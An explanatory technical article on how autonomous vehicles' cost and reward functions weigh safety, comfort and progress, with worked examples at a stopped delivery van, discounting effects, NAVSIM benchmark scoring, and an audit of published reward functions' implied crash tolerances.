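# Objective functions for autonomous vehicles: value trade-offs and their transparency

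## What does an autonomous vehicle optimise, and where is that written down?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or delivery robot whose software does some or all of the driving. The software usually chooses each movement by scoring several options and taking the best. The formula or learned model that produces the score is called an objective function. It determines how much delay or discomfort is acceptable to avoid a given risk, mostly in ordinary driving rather than in ethical dilemmas.

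Suppose a driverless car pulls up behind a delivery van that has stopped on a street with one lane in each direction. The car can wait until the van moves or cross the centre line to pass. Waiting delays the passenger and the traffic behind. Passing puts the car briefly in the path of oncoming vehicles, which the van partly hides, and brings it close to a delivery driver who may step into the road. A human driver weighs all this without putting numbers on it, but the car's developers have to give its software some way to rank waiting against passing, even if they never write it out as a formula.

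### From the sensors to a chosen path

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis, outlines the steps in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a neural network that merges their readings into a set of objects and their positions. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead but the lanes are physically clear, and the network's signal can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A further component uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car (paths with the speeds along them). A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving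 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests the trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if it breaks a limit or risks a collision.

In the van example, the first steps identify a stationary vehicle, perhaps a person beside it, and an oncoming cyclist with a predicted speed. This information alone doesn't determine whether to pass. The planner proposes possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds, compares them, and selects one. The preference between waiting and passing enters in that comparison.

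*Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) describes software that explicitly compares ready-made behaviours, such as following the lane or changing lanes. It estimates a cost for each and runs the one with the lowest cost. The cost depends on expected travel speed, the route and a penalty for changing lanes. Following the lane has the lowest cost as long as the lane fits the route. In one test, the route led across a two-lane road to an exit lane, and the cost comparison led the car to change lanes twice in a row, although nobody had programmed a double lane change.

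A vehicle usually has more than one such score. The router described in *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ran in the software of Ike, a self-driving truck company, and of Nuro, which bought Ike and used the router for delivery robots. It changes lanes to take the shorter of two routes when the penalty for lane changes is low, but takes the longer route when the penalty is higher. At a lower level, a steering controller trades off holding the path against turning the wheel gently. Learned systems also work at different levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some that choose a manoeuvre, some that output a trajectory and some that command steering and acceleration directly. If a car tends to avoid crossing the centre line, the cause could therefore be its router, planner or controller,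 and anyone looking for the car's objective may have to examine all three.

### Costs, rewards and values

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give about the simplest cost function a car can have. It adds up two things over the next stretch of road:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The software calculates the steering commands that minimise the total. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each term counts relative to the other. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from its path. A weight can represent a real expense, such as wear on the steering, or engineers can adjust it until the car drives as they want.

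A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so that more is better. Economists call the score of a whole outcome its utility. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare the terms used in different fields and find that they mostly refer to the same quantity, so a flaw in a reward function would also be a flaw in the equivalent cost function.

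Some limits should be hard constraints, which no plan may break however well it scores, rather than terms in a sum. Gerdes and Thornton argue that engineers should treat hitting a pedestrian this way, instead of giving it a million times the weight of a jerk of the steering wheel. Very lopsided weights can cause problems in the calculation and produce extreme movements, and they obscure which aim has priority. But hard constraints can conflict, leaving no permitted plan. A common remedy is the soft constraint, which holds while some plan can satisfy it and becomes a very large penalty when none can.

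A policy is the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does, and today it is often a neural network. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, and receives a number, the reward, at every step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on the subject, defines the return in the simplest case as the sum of these step rewards. For a trip of T steps:

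G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

The same policy will earn different returns on different days, because other people's behaviour varies. The objective is therefore the expected return, the average over everything that might happen, with each possibility counted in proportion to its probability:

J(π) = E[G]

Here π is the policy and E is the expected value. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more than later ones.

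An example from Knox and colleagues shows how an average can hide an important difference between policies. Suppose the reward is the share of the route that the car covers. One policy always stops exactly halfway, so its expected return is 0.5. Another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest, so its expected return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 0.5. The two policies score the same, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have the service that cancels half the time than the one that always drops them halfway to work. The share of the route covered is therefore a poor measure of what a passenger wants from a trip.

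*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, defines the value of a situation as the total reward the learner can expect to collect from then on. Crossing the centre line may bring an immediate penalty, but the van's new position can still have a high value because the road ahead is open. The value function is therefore a forecast that depends entirely on the rewards. The term can mislead because moral values, such as how much a pedestrian's safety matters relative to a rider's time, enter earlier, when someone decides what earns reward and how much.

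### Three places where an objective can sit

An objective is easiest to inspect when engineers wrote it by hand as a formula, like the router's lane-change cost, but even then the documentation can be incomplete. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function together with the discount factor, the conditions that end a trip and the length of a time step. The reviewers had to get the details missing from the other nine by contacting the researchers. For eight publications, the researchers also explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily. These were research prototypes, and tuning is a normal part of engineering, but a weight chosen because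 it made training work is weak evidence of what anybody thinks a minute of delay is worth.

An objective can also be a score that an algorithm learns from data, such as people's choices between pairs of drives. In older methods, engineers choose which factors count, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one. A neural network can learn a score without such a list. But Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned score without already knowing the right one, and nobody knows the right one for driving.

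The last place to find the objective is the training data. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce recorded driving, and each recorded action is treated as correct for its situation. No explicit term for safety or delay is needed. If the recorded drivers squeeze past stopped vans, the policy will tend to do the same, so whoever selects the recordings makes the trade-off between safety and delay. Waymo reports that it historically relied heavily on "high-quality manual driving data" and that its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Someone applied a standard of quality to the manual driving, and that standard is part of the objective even if nobody expressed it as a number.

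Commercial systems mix these approaches. Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, uses a critic (a trained model that grades driving) to find faults and help correct them, and keeps hard limits in the validation layer. The critic grades safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness through turns and comfort under braking. Waymo's two posts name these qualities but give no reward formula, weights or grading standard, so a reader cannot tell from them how long the car would wait behind the van.

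Other developers put still more of the objective into training. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. He considers these systems risky, though he is talking about Waymo's rivals. Whatever its safety record, a purely end-to-end design has no separate planner with a list of cost terms to read. How it weighs competing goals is encoded in the network's parameters, and the readable evidence of that weighting is the data and rewards used in training.

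### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much of a car's behaviour an objective function determines depends on whether a person or the system is driving. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers lane centring or adaptive cruise control, and level 2 covers both at once. SAE calls these features driver support and states in its summary chart that the person is driving whenever they are on, even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while engaged. At level 3, which includes features for traffic jams, a person must still take over on request. A level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, doesn't need a person to take over but works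 only within limits. A level 5 system would work everywhere.

When a car with driver assistance is behind the van, the software may keep it in its lane and at a distance, but the person in the driver's seat is still responsible for deciding whether to pass and can override the software if it starts to pull out. In a driverless taxi nobody in the car has that job, so the objective function and its constraints determine whether the car passes. The same weight can therefore have a minor effect on comfort in one vehicle and affect other people's safety in another. Waymo adds that human supervision can smooth over situations that a driverless car would have to resolve, and for that reason calls the step-by-step improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit". The argument favours Waymo's own way of building cars, but the point about supervision seems right, because the software's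 own choice is never tested if a supervisor steers round every van.

### Why the aims conflict on an ordinary street

Gerdes and Thornton note that in the vast majority of situations a car can drive smoothly, obey the law and avoid collisions at the same time. They simulated a mild and common exception, a blocked lane. When both edges of the lane were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue, which made the obstruction bigger for everyone behind. With softer boundaries, it passed on the left where that was allowed and no traffic was coming, or used the shoulder. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, studied the problem on a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the design choices visibly affected the driving there too.

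Safety rules can conflict with each other, not only with convenience. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) reports planning results for a car overtaking a stationary vehicle. When keeping to the lane had priority, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. When clearance had priority, the car crossed the lane boundary.

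Engineers disagree about whether software should treat traffic laws, such as a ban on crossing the centre line, as strict rules or as costs to weigh against other goals. In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton favoured strict rules for collisions and weighing costs for traffic law, because that is roughly how people drive. Human drivers roll through four-way stops, and Google's early cars had trouble there because they waited for the others to stop. Gerdes later argued more strictly, in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, that a vehicle should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. Under that rule, a car standing safely behind a van may not cross a prohibited centre line to pass it, whereas under the earlier view, enough delay could justify passing.

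Counting everyone the car affects adds more aims. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car, and they expect the right balance to differ between regions and between vehicles. At the van, the rider and the people queuing behind want the car to move, while the oncoming cyclist would prefer it to wait. The car also can't see round the van. Edging out for a better view or waiting longer may lower the risk but adds delay, and some risk remains however carefully the car passes.

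Leaving an aim out of an objective function is still a choice, because it gives that aim no weight. Knox and colleagues describe a function that rewards progress but has no term for the passenger's experience. A car trained on it may accelerate hard and jerk. They also describe a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like. The car stops in time, so a count of collisions stays at zero, but for a moment the passenger does not know whether the driver has seen the need to slow down.

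## How does one formula combine safety, comfort and progress?

The most common way to handle these conflicts is to give every aim its own score and add the scores up. Li and colleagues describe a weighted linear sum as the usual reward function in current research on learned driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that researchers use into four categories, which gives the general form

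reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Most of the reviewed publications simply add the terms, often without weights. The size of each unweighted term then determines how much it counts, so leaving out the weights doesn't make the aims equally important. If a collision scores −100 and every metre of progress scores +1, one collision cancels out 100 metres of progress, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

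### What each term measures

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise. A scrape at low speed then costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some researchers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and objects, and others use the damage that a simulator calculates, which is extremely hard to work out for a real crash. One formula in the review makes the penalty grow with the car's speed v at impact:

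safety = −x × (v² + 0.5)

Here x is a number the developers choose. With v in metres per second, the penalty is 1.5x for a collision at 1 m/s and 100.5x for one at 10 m/s, 67 times as much.

Both formulas give a near miss and a wide berth the same score, zero. To separate them, some rewards use time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction:

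safety = −1 / TTC if TTC is below a chosen threshold, otherwise 0

A car 20 metres behind the stopped van and approaching at 10 m/s has a TTC of two seconds and loses half a point at that moment, if the threshold is above two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to distance because a small gap can be harmless when both vehicles move at the same speed, while a short TTC requires an immediate response. They recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous risk term. This can count the same danger twice, unless the risk term also represents a separate harm, such as frightening a cyclist.

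Progress terms reward speed or distance gained, or penalise every time step before arrival. A reward for distance travelled also goes to a car that drives away from its destination, so the reviewers favour distance along the planned route. Other terms penalise any deviation from a target speed, usually the speed limit, even in rain or heavy traffic. A few add points for overtaking, which on their own would favour passing the van.

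Comfort terms usually penalise acceleration, sharp steering and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Nine of the reviewed publications have no comfort term. Two others penalise hard braking, which can conflict with safety when only hard braking will prevent a crash.

Traffic-rule terms mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits. None of the reviewed rewards strictly enforces the speed limit. The penalty grows with the excess speed, so a large enough gain in progress can outweigh it. None of the rewards adjusts to the driving context either, although the right balance on a motorway may be wrong beside a school.

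Terms can also interact in unplanned ways. Li and colleagues give the example of a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, which helps a car learn to keep to the road. Combined with a safety term, this reward may teach the car to follow slower vehicles indefinitely. They conclude that such reward shaping speeds up learning but can change which behaviour scores best.

### The delivery van in points

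A made-up calculation for the car behind the van shows how the terms combine. Suppose the software charges 1 point for each second of delay and the van will move in 20 seconds, so waiting costs 20 points. Passing now avoids that cost but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If the collision penalty is C, passing has an expected cost of C/100,000, and the two options score equally when

C / 100,000 = 20, so C = 2,000,000

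The car waits if the collision penalty is above the break-even value of two million points, and passes if it is below. Points have meaning only relative to each other, so multiplying every term by ten would leave the car's behaviour unchanged. At the break-even penalty, one collision counts as much as two million seconds of waiting, or about 23 days.

Now suppose the discomfort of swerving round the van counts 5 points against passing. Passing then saves only 15 points, and the break-even penalty falls to 1,500,000. For any penalty between 1,500,000 and 2,000,000, the car passes if its objective function has no comfort term and waits if it has one. The comfort term is meant for the passenger, but it also changes how much risk the car imposes on the oncoming cyclist.

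The result also depends on the risk estimate. With a collision penalty of 10,000,000 points and a true risk of 1 in 100,000, passing has an expected penalty of 100 points, so the car waits. If the software understates the risk tenfold, the expected penalty falls to 10 points. Adding 5 for the swerve gives 15, less than the 20 points for waiting, so the car passes. Cutting the collision penalty to 1,000,000 while keeping the correct risk estimate would have the same effect. The weights alone therefore don't show how cautious the car is. An observer who sees it pass also can't tell whether its collision penalty is low or its risk estimate is too optimistic.

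### Time steps, discounting and the horizon

The calculation counted all 20 seconds of waiting in full. Many objective functions discount later seconds, or stop counting at a horizon. With a discount factor γ and a horizon of H steps, the return that Li and colleagues define can take this form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(H−1)R_H

If the van example has no swerve penalty and a collision would happen at once, the collision penalty counts in full. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, waiting 20 seconds loses the car 18.2 points, and the break-even collision penalty falls from 2,000,000 to about 1,820,000. If the software instead uses steps of a tenth of a second, deducts 0.1 points per step and keeps γ at 0.99, it applies the discount ten times a second. Waiting then loses the car only 8.7 points, and the break-even penalty is about 870,000. The weights per second are unchanged, but a car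 with a collision penalty of 1,000,000 would now wait where it previously passed.

Forgetting to rescale the deduction has the opposite effect. At 1 point per step, ten steps a second and no discount, the car loses 200 points by waiting, so it waits only if the penalty exceeds 20,000,000 points. This is why the incomplete documentation that Knox and colleagues found matters.

A short planning horizon leaves out some consequences. A planner that looks only four seconds ahead counts 4 points for waiting, which lowers the break-even penalty to 400,000. It could also miss the main danger if the car would meet the cyclist in the sixth second. Developers can correct both errors by adding an estimate of what happens after the horizon, as a value function does in reinforcement learning, but the trade-off then depends on the quality of that estimate.

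Discounting also matters in an example that Abouelazm and colleagues take from Knox and colleagues. An obstacle blocks the road, and the car drives into it because the accumulated penalty for standing still would exceed the penalty for crashing. If standing still loses 1 point a second and there is no discount, a long enough wait outweighs any finite collision penalty. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty for waiting forever adds up to 100 points, so a collision penalty above 100 rules out deliberately crashing to end the delay. With a collision penalty of 50, crashing scores better once the expected wait reaches about 69 seconds.

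### Charging for risk before a crash

Raising the collision penalty could remove this particular fault, but the car would still get no warning from the reward until it hit something. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add a penalty that starts earlier. It depends on the distance to another vehicle or obstacle, lengthwise (dₓ) and sideways (d_y):

risk penalty = [((|dₓ| − cₓ) / rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−P)

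The values cₓ and c_y are half the combined length and width of the two vehicles, so they mark the point of contact. The values rₓ and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents set how fast the penalty falls and whether lengthwise or sideways distance matters more. The penalty is 1 at contact. With P = 4, the value used in the experiments, it drops to 1/16 when the gap in one direction equals the desired clearance and the gap in the other is zero.

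The objective uses this formula twice. The first version uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The second bases them on speed and on a worst case in which the car accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes gently. For a stationary van and the paper's settings, this gives a lengthwise clearance of about 5.7 metres at 4 m/s and 9.7 metres at 6 m/s. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second version uses time to collision instead. When several vehicles are nearby, the objective counts only the one with the highest risk.

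With the published weights, the reward for an ordinary step is

reward = progress − risk + 0.25 × driving style + 0.0625 × comfort + traffic rules

Progress runs from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at the top speed of 6 m/s. Risk is the average of the two risk penalties. The driving style term penalises straying from the lane centre or from the desired 4 m/s, the comfort term penalises acceleration, jerk and steering, and breaking a traffic rule carries a 1-point penalty. Certain events end the run, and their score replaces the sum. Reaching the goal scores 25 or 50 points, leaving the road scores −50, and a collision scores between −25 and −50, depending on speed. Running out of time carries no penalty, because the researchers didn't want to discourage necessary waiting.

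The paper presents these aims as a hierarchy with traffic rules above progress, but the sum doesn't enforce that order. A car in the middle of its lane with nobody near would score about −0.06 a step if it drove steadily through a red light at 6 m/s, even if every step counted as a violation, and about −0.13 if it stood still. The experiments used intersections without traffic lights, so this case never arose, but it shows that a ranking can be lost when developers turn it into weights. The researchers weighted progress heavily because, with too small a weight, the car may learn never to move.

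A car with a camera and lidar was trained on seven intersections in the driving simulator CARLA and tested on three others. Each version of the reward added terms to the previous one. The table gives the percentage of test runs with each outcome at traffic densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 is the maximum.

| Reward used in training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
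| Traffic rules and progress | 34.2 / 26.6 / 21.2 | 42.5 / 55.6 / 61.9 | 23.2 / 17.7 / 16.7 |
| With driving style and comfort | 64.0 / 45.5 / 36.3 | 35.5 / 53.9 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| With risk as well | 73.1 / 60.6 / 48.4 | 19.6 / 30.5 / 38.8 | 7.3 / 8.9 / 12.8 |

The risk term reduced collisions. The paper's abstract gives an average fall of 21%, which matches the difference in percentage points between the last two rows, while the proportional fall is about 42%. But cars left the road more often, which offset a little under half of the reduction in collisions. A likely cause is that, at every step, the risk term favors steering away from other vehicles. The penalties for ending a run don't explain the increase, because the penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as the penalty for any collision.

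In light traffic, the car with the risk term was also slightly faster on average than the car without it (3.47 against 3.26 m/s), while in the densest traffic it was slightly slower (2.78 against 2.91 m/s). Reducing risk therefore didn't always slow the car. No version used a simple time-to-collision penalty alone, so the experiment supports adding a risk term but can't show that this elaborate one is better than a simple one. The car still crashed in a fifth to two-fifths of its runs, which is far too often for commercial driving.

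### Multiplying by pass/fail gates

If a formula adds scores for safety, comfort and progress, enough progress can make up for almost any shortfall in the other two. Multiplication prevents this within a single scene, because one factor of zero makes the whole score zero. Li and colleagues describe CaRL, a recent training method that mainly rewards completing the route. When the vehicle commits a violation, CaRL multiplies the reward by a factor below one or ends the run.

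The best-known score of this kind comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that tests planners on recorded city driving. A planner proposes a four-second trajectory, and the benchmark simulates it among other road users who move exactly as they did in the recording. The score is

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines each term. The collision factor is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits something like a traffic cone. The road factor is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Inside the brackets, time to collision scores 1 if it stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise, and comfort also scores either 1 or 0. Progress is the distance covered as a share of what a rule-based reference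 planner could safely cover.

Suppose the reference planner finds a safe way round the delivery van. A car that passes with good margins can score 1, and one that hits the delivery driver scores 0, however fast it was. A car that waits makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that passes fully and comfortably but with a TTC below 0.9 seconds also scores 0.58, because TTC and progress have equal weight within the brackets. If the reference planner can't safely cover five metres, however, the benchmark disregards low progress. This is quite possible, because the planner's standard version tries paths only up to one metre either side of the lane centre.

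The gate is also weaker when the outcome is uncertain. Multiplication prevents progress from offsetting a crash within one scene, but NAVSIM averages its score over all scenes, so a crash loses at most one scene's points and progress in other scenes can make up for it. If passing scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it ends in a crash, and waiting always scores 0.58, then passing has the higher average until the chance of a crash reaches 5/12, or 42%. The weighted sum in the van example, with its penalty of 2,000,000, stopped favouring passing when the chance of a crash reached 1 in 100,000.

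This matters mainly because researchers use the score to build planners as well as to compare them. The score began as the objective function of the Predictive Driver Model, the planner it is named after. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that this planner selects the candidate trajectory with the highest score. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to construct training rewards and to grade the result, so the score's weights become part of what the car learns.

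*NAVSIM* takes its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from the reference planner and an earlier competition. It defends them by noting that equal weights would have left the top three entries in its 2024 challenge in the same order. That shows the ranking of finished planners is fairly stable, but a planner trained with different weights might drive differently.

A single total can also hide a trade-off between safety and progress. The human drivers in the NAVSIM test set score 94.8 out of 100. They score 100 on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5. The best version of the camera-only planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) has almost the same total, 94.6, but scores 99.1 on collisions. It must have made up the difference on progress, because the humans had almost nothing left to gain elsewhere. The human scores are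 somewhat inflated because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human driver scored below 80.

The four-second horizon is also short. In *NAVSIM*'s tests of horizons from two to eight seconds, scores over longer horizons agreed better with results from full simulations, in which the planner keeps updating its path. *S2Planner* (2026) also cautions that the score measures one trajectory against a fixed future, which leaves out how other road users would react.

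### When a human driver's violation opens the gate

The second version of the benchmark, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), addresses some of these limits. It adds gates for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights, adds a term for lane keeping, and splits comfort into two terms. The weights inside the brackets are now 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and the two comfort terms, for a total of 16. In the simulation, nearby vehicles react to the car, but pedestrians don't. A second stage starts the planner from artificial scenes near the end of its first trajectory, and the benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in results from full simulations, compared with 70% for a single stage.

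More gates create a difficulty at the delivery van, because passing it means driving in the oncoming lane. Cao and colleagues therefore forgive a violation if the human driver in the recording also committed it, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. If the recorded driver passed the van, a planner that does the same can score 1. If the recorded driver waited, the direction gate can reduce the score for passing to 0, while waiting scores at least 11/16 if it passes every other test. The exception also prevents errors in the map or traffic-light labels from counting against a planner, but Cao and colleagues warn that it could hide important failures.

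Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how this rule affects the training data for GTRS, a planner that learns to score 16,384 candidate trajectories for each scene. If the human driver fails a test, the program that prepares this data marks every candidate as passing it. This happened in 12,576 of 103,288 training scenes, or 12%, mostly for lane keeping. In the median scene where the driver failed lane keeping, 14,391 candidates also failed but were marked as passing.

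Guo and colleagues then trained the planner a little further, once with the forgiveness rule and once without it. Without it, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in the test scenes where the rule had applied, but the planner's successive plans became less consistent. The two versions were indistinguishable by overall score, even when forgiveness was switched off in the scoring.

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports a more serious failure in one software configuration. A planner that received no information about other road users scored 79.6 and ranked above a replay of the human driver. A numerical fault had sent the simulated trajectories off course, including the human's, and the forgiveness rule excused the planner's failures because the human replay had also failed. When the researchers replaced the faulty calculation but kept the forgiveness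 rule, this planner came last again in a control set of 450 scenes.

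## How many crashes does a reward function accept?

The break-even penalty in the van example concerned one decision. The same calculation for a whole trip gives the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally, which can be compared with human drivers' crash rate. Knox and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, as one of eight checks on the reward functions in the 19 publications they reviewed, all from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen appeared at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and most of the rest at venues for automated driving. The audit therefore covers good academic work, most of it done in simulators.

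| Check | Sign of a problem | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for its outcome | 13 of 19 publications |
| Preference order | A drive that people consider worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | The break-even crash rate is higher than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained car does something unwanted because it earns points | No blatant case, one subtle one |
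| Missing aims | An outcome that matters has no term | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Developers tuned the reward until the car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The reward, discount, ending conditions or step length are missing | 9 of 10 publications |

Failing one of the top four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the bottom four is a warning. For example, a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs counts damage to the car twice. But deleting the collision penalty would leave out injuries, and deleting the repair term would leave out ordinary wear.

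Tuning a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because the reward is supposed to define the task. If developers change it until one learning algorithm performs well, they fit the task to that algorithm, which makes later comparisons with other algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues also suspect that the final training usually runs longer than the tuning did, so nobody has seen what the chosen weights lead to. They accept changes to a reward when the designers have learned more about what they want by watching the car.

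### A crash halfway or a parked car

People find it hard to put a number on a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, which is obviously better. They could score both for nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth's task. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine.

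The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator is an extreme case. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same as 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 points, while one that stays parked scores 0. In CIRL, a method from 2018, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting a pedestrian. It makes up for that penalty in under two tenths of a second of driving.

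A car trained on these rewards wouldn't seek out crashes, because finishing the trip scores even higher (1,003 points in the CARLA example). A crash lowers the score mainly because the car misses the points for the rest of the trip. But a trip certain to end in a crash halfway would still score higher than no trip at all.

These totals leave out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. Including it would not improve the result for the seven rewards, because a crash comes at the end of the drive and discounting shrinks its penalty more than the points earned on the way.

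### Working out the indifference point

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so the question becomes how likely a crash has to be before parking scores better. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking score equally when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At that probability there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. For a route of length L, the distance per crash is therefore

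km per crash = L × (p/(1 − p) + 0.5)

Suppose a successful 1 km trip scores +100, staying parked scores 0 and a trip with a crash scores −900. Driving and staying parked then score equally when the probability of a successful trip is p = 900/1,000 = 0.9. At that rate the car completes nine trips for each crash, or 9.5 km per crash if the crashed trip counts as half a kilometre. A car that crashes every 10 km would therefore score higher by driving than by staying parked.

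The indifference point also depends on the score for parking. If a parked car loses 50 points for missing its deadline, the indifference point falls to about 6.2 km per crash, even though the score for a crash hasn't changed.

A realistic standard needs a much larger penalty. If a successful 10 km trip still scores 100 points and parking scores 0, a crash must score about −5,000,000 for driving to outscore parking on average only above 500,000 km per crash. With a crash score of −900 and the same trip length, driving and parking would score equally at 95 km per crash.

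LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, has the stricter of the two remaining rewards. It uses the speed-dependent collision penalty described earlier, with x = 1,000. A successful 40-metre trip scores about −31, staying parked until the time limit scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342, so the indifference point is 1.02 km per crash. (The audit's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash, but its formula gives −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published result.) The other reward, from a 2018 project on intersections with blocked views, gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Its indifference point is 0.11 km per crash, or about five successful crossings for each collision.

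For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes of US drivers by age. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most crashes per kilometre, about one every 75,000 km when sober, and are still allowed to drive. Drunk driving is illegal. They estimate its risk at 37 times the sober rate, or roughly one crash every 2,000 km for a drunk 16–17-year-old. The most risk that Americans tolerate lies roughly between these two rates. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenager. Even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

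The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor scrapes that a simulator counts, and a 20-metre route across a blind intersection includes none of the easy driving that makes up most human mileage. But neither difference explains a gap of 2,000, and one collision for every five crossings would be unacceptable at any intersection.

### Two drivers from 2025

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use the reward with multiplied penalties mentioned earlier, which is simpler than those in the audit:

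reward = share of the route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − T

The shares add up to 100 points for a full route. The soft factors apply to violations such as speeding, while a collision ends the run and T deducts 1 point. Without the soft factors and discounting, a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked scores 0, so this reward also fails the preference-order check. On the 1 km routes used for training, a car that crashes after more than 10 metres scores higher than a parked one.

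The design has a good defence. The highest possible score goes to a car that completes the route without a violation, and would do so even with a penalty of a million points. The size of the penalty matters only when the car can't avoid all risk, as at the delivery van. If the reward is undiscounted, waiting there doesn't lower the total reward, because the rest of the route is still worth the same, so the car should wait to avoid even a tiny chance of a crash.

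But the training does discount later points, by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step at ten steps a second, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on this to give the car a reason to hurry. Waiting 20 seconds multiplies all later points by 0.13. At the car's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, with half the route left, driving on now is worth about 4.6 points, compared with about 0.6 after the wait. Passing therefore scores higher than waiting until the chance of an immediate crash reaches roughly 70%. Almost the entire trade-off between delay and safety comes from a discount factor that the researchers took from standard settings for training on Atari games.

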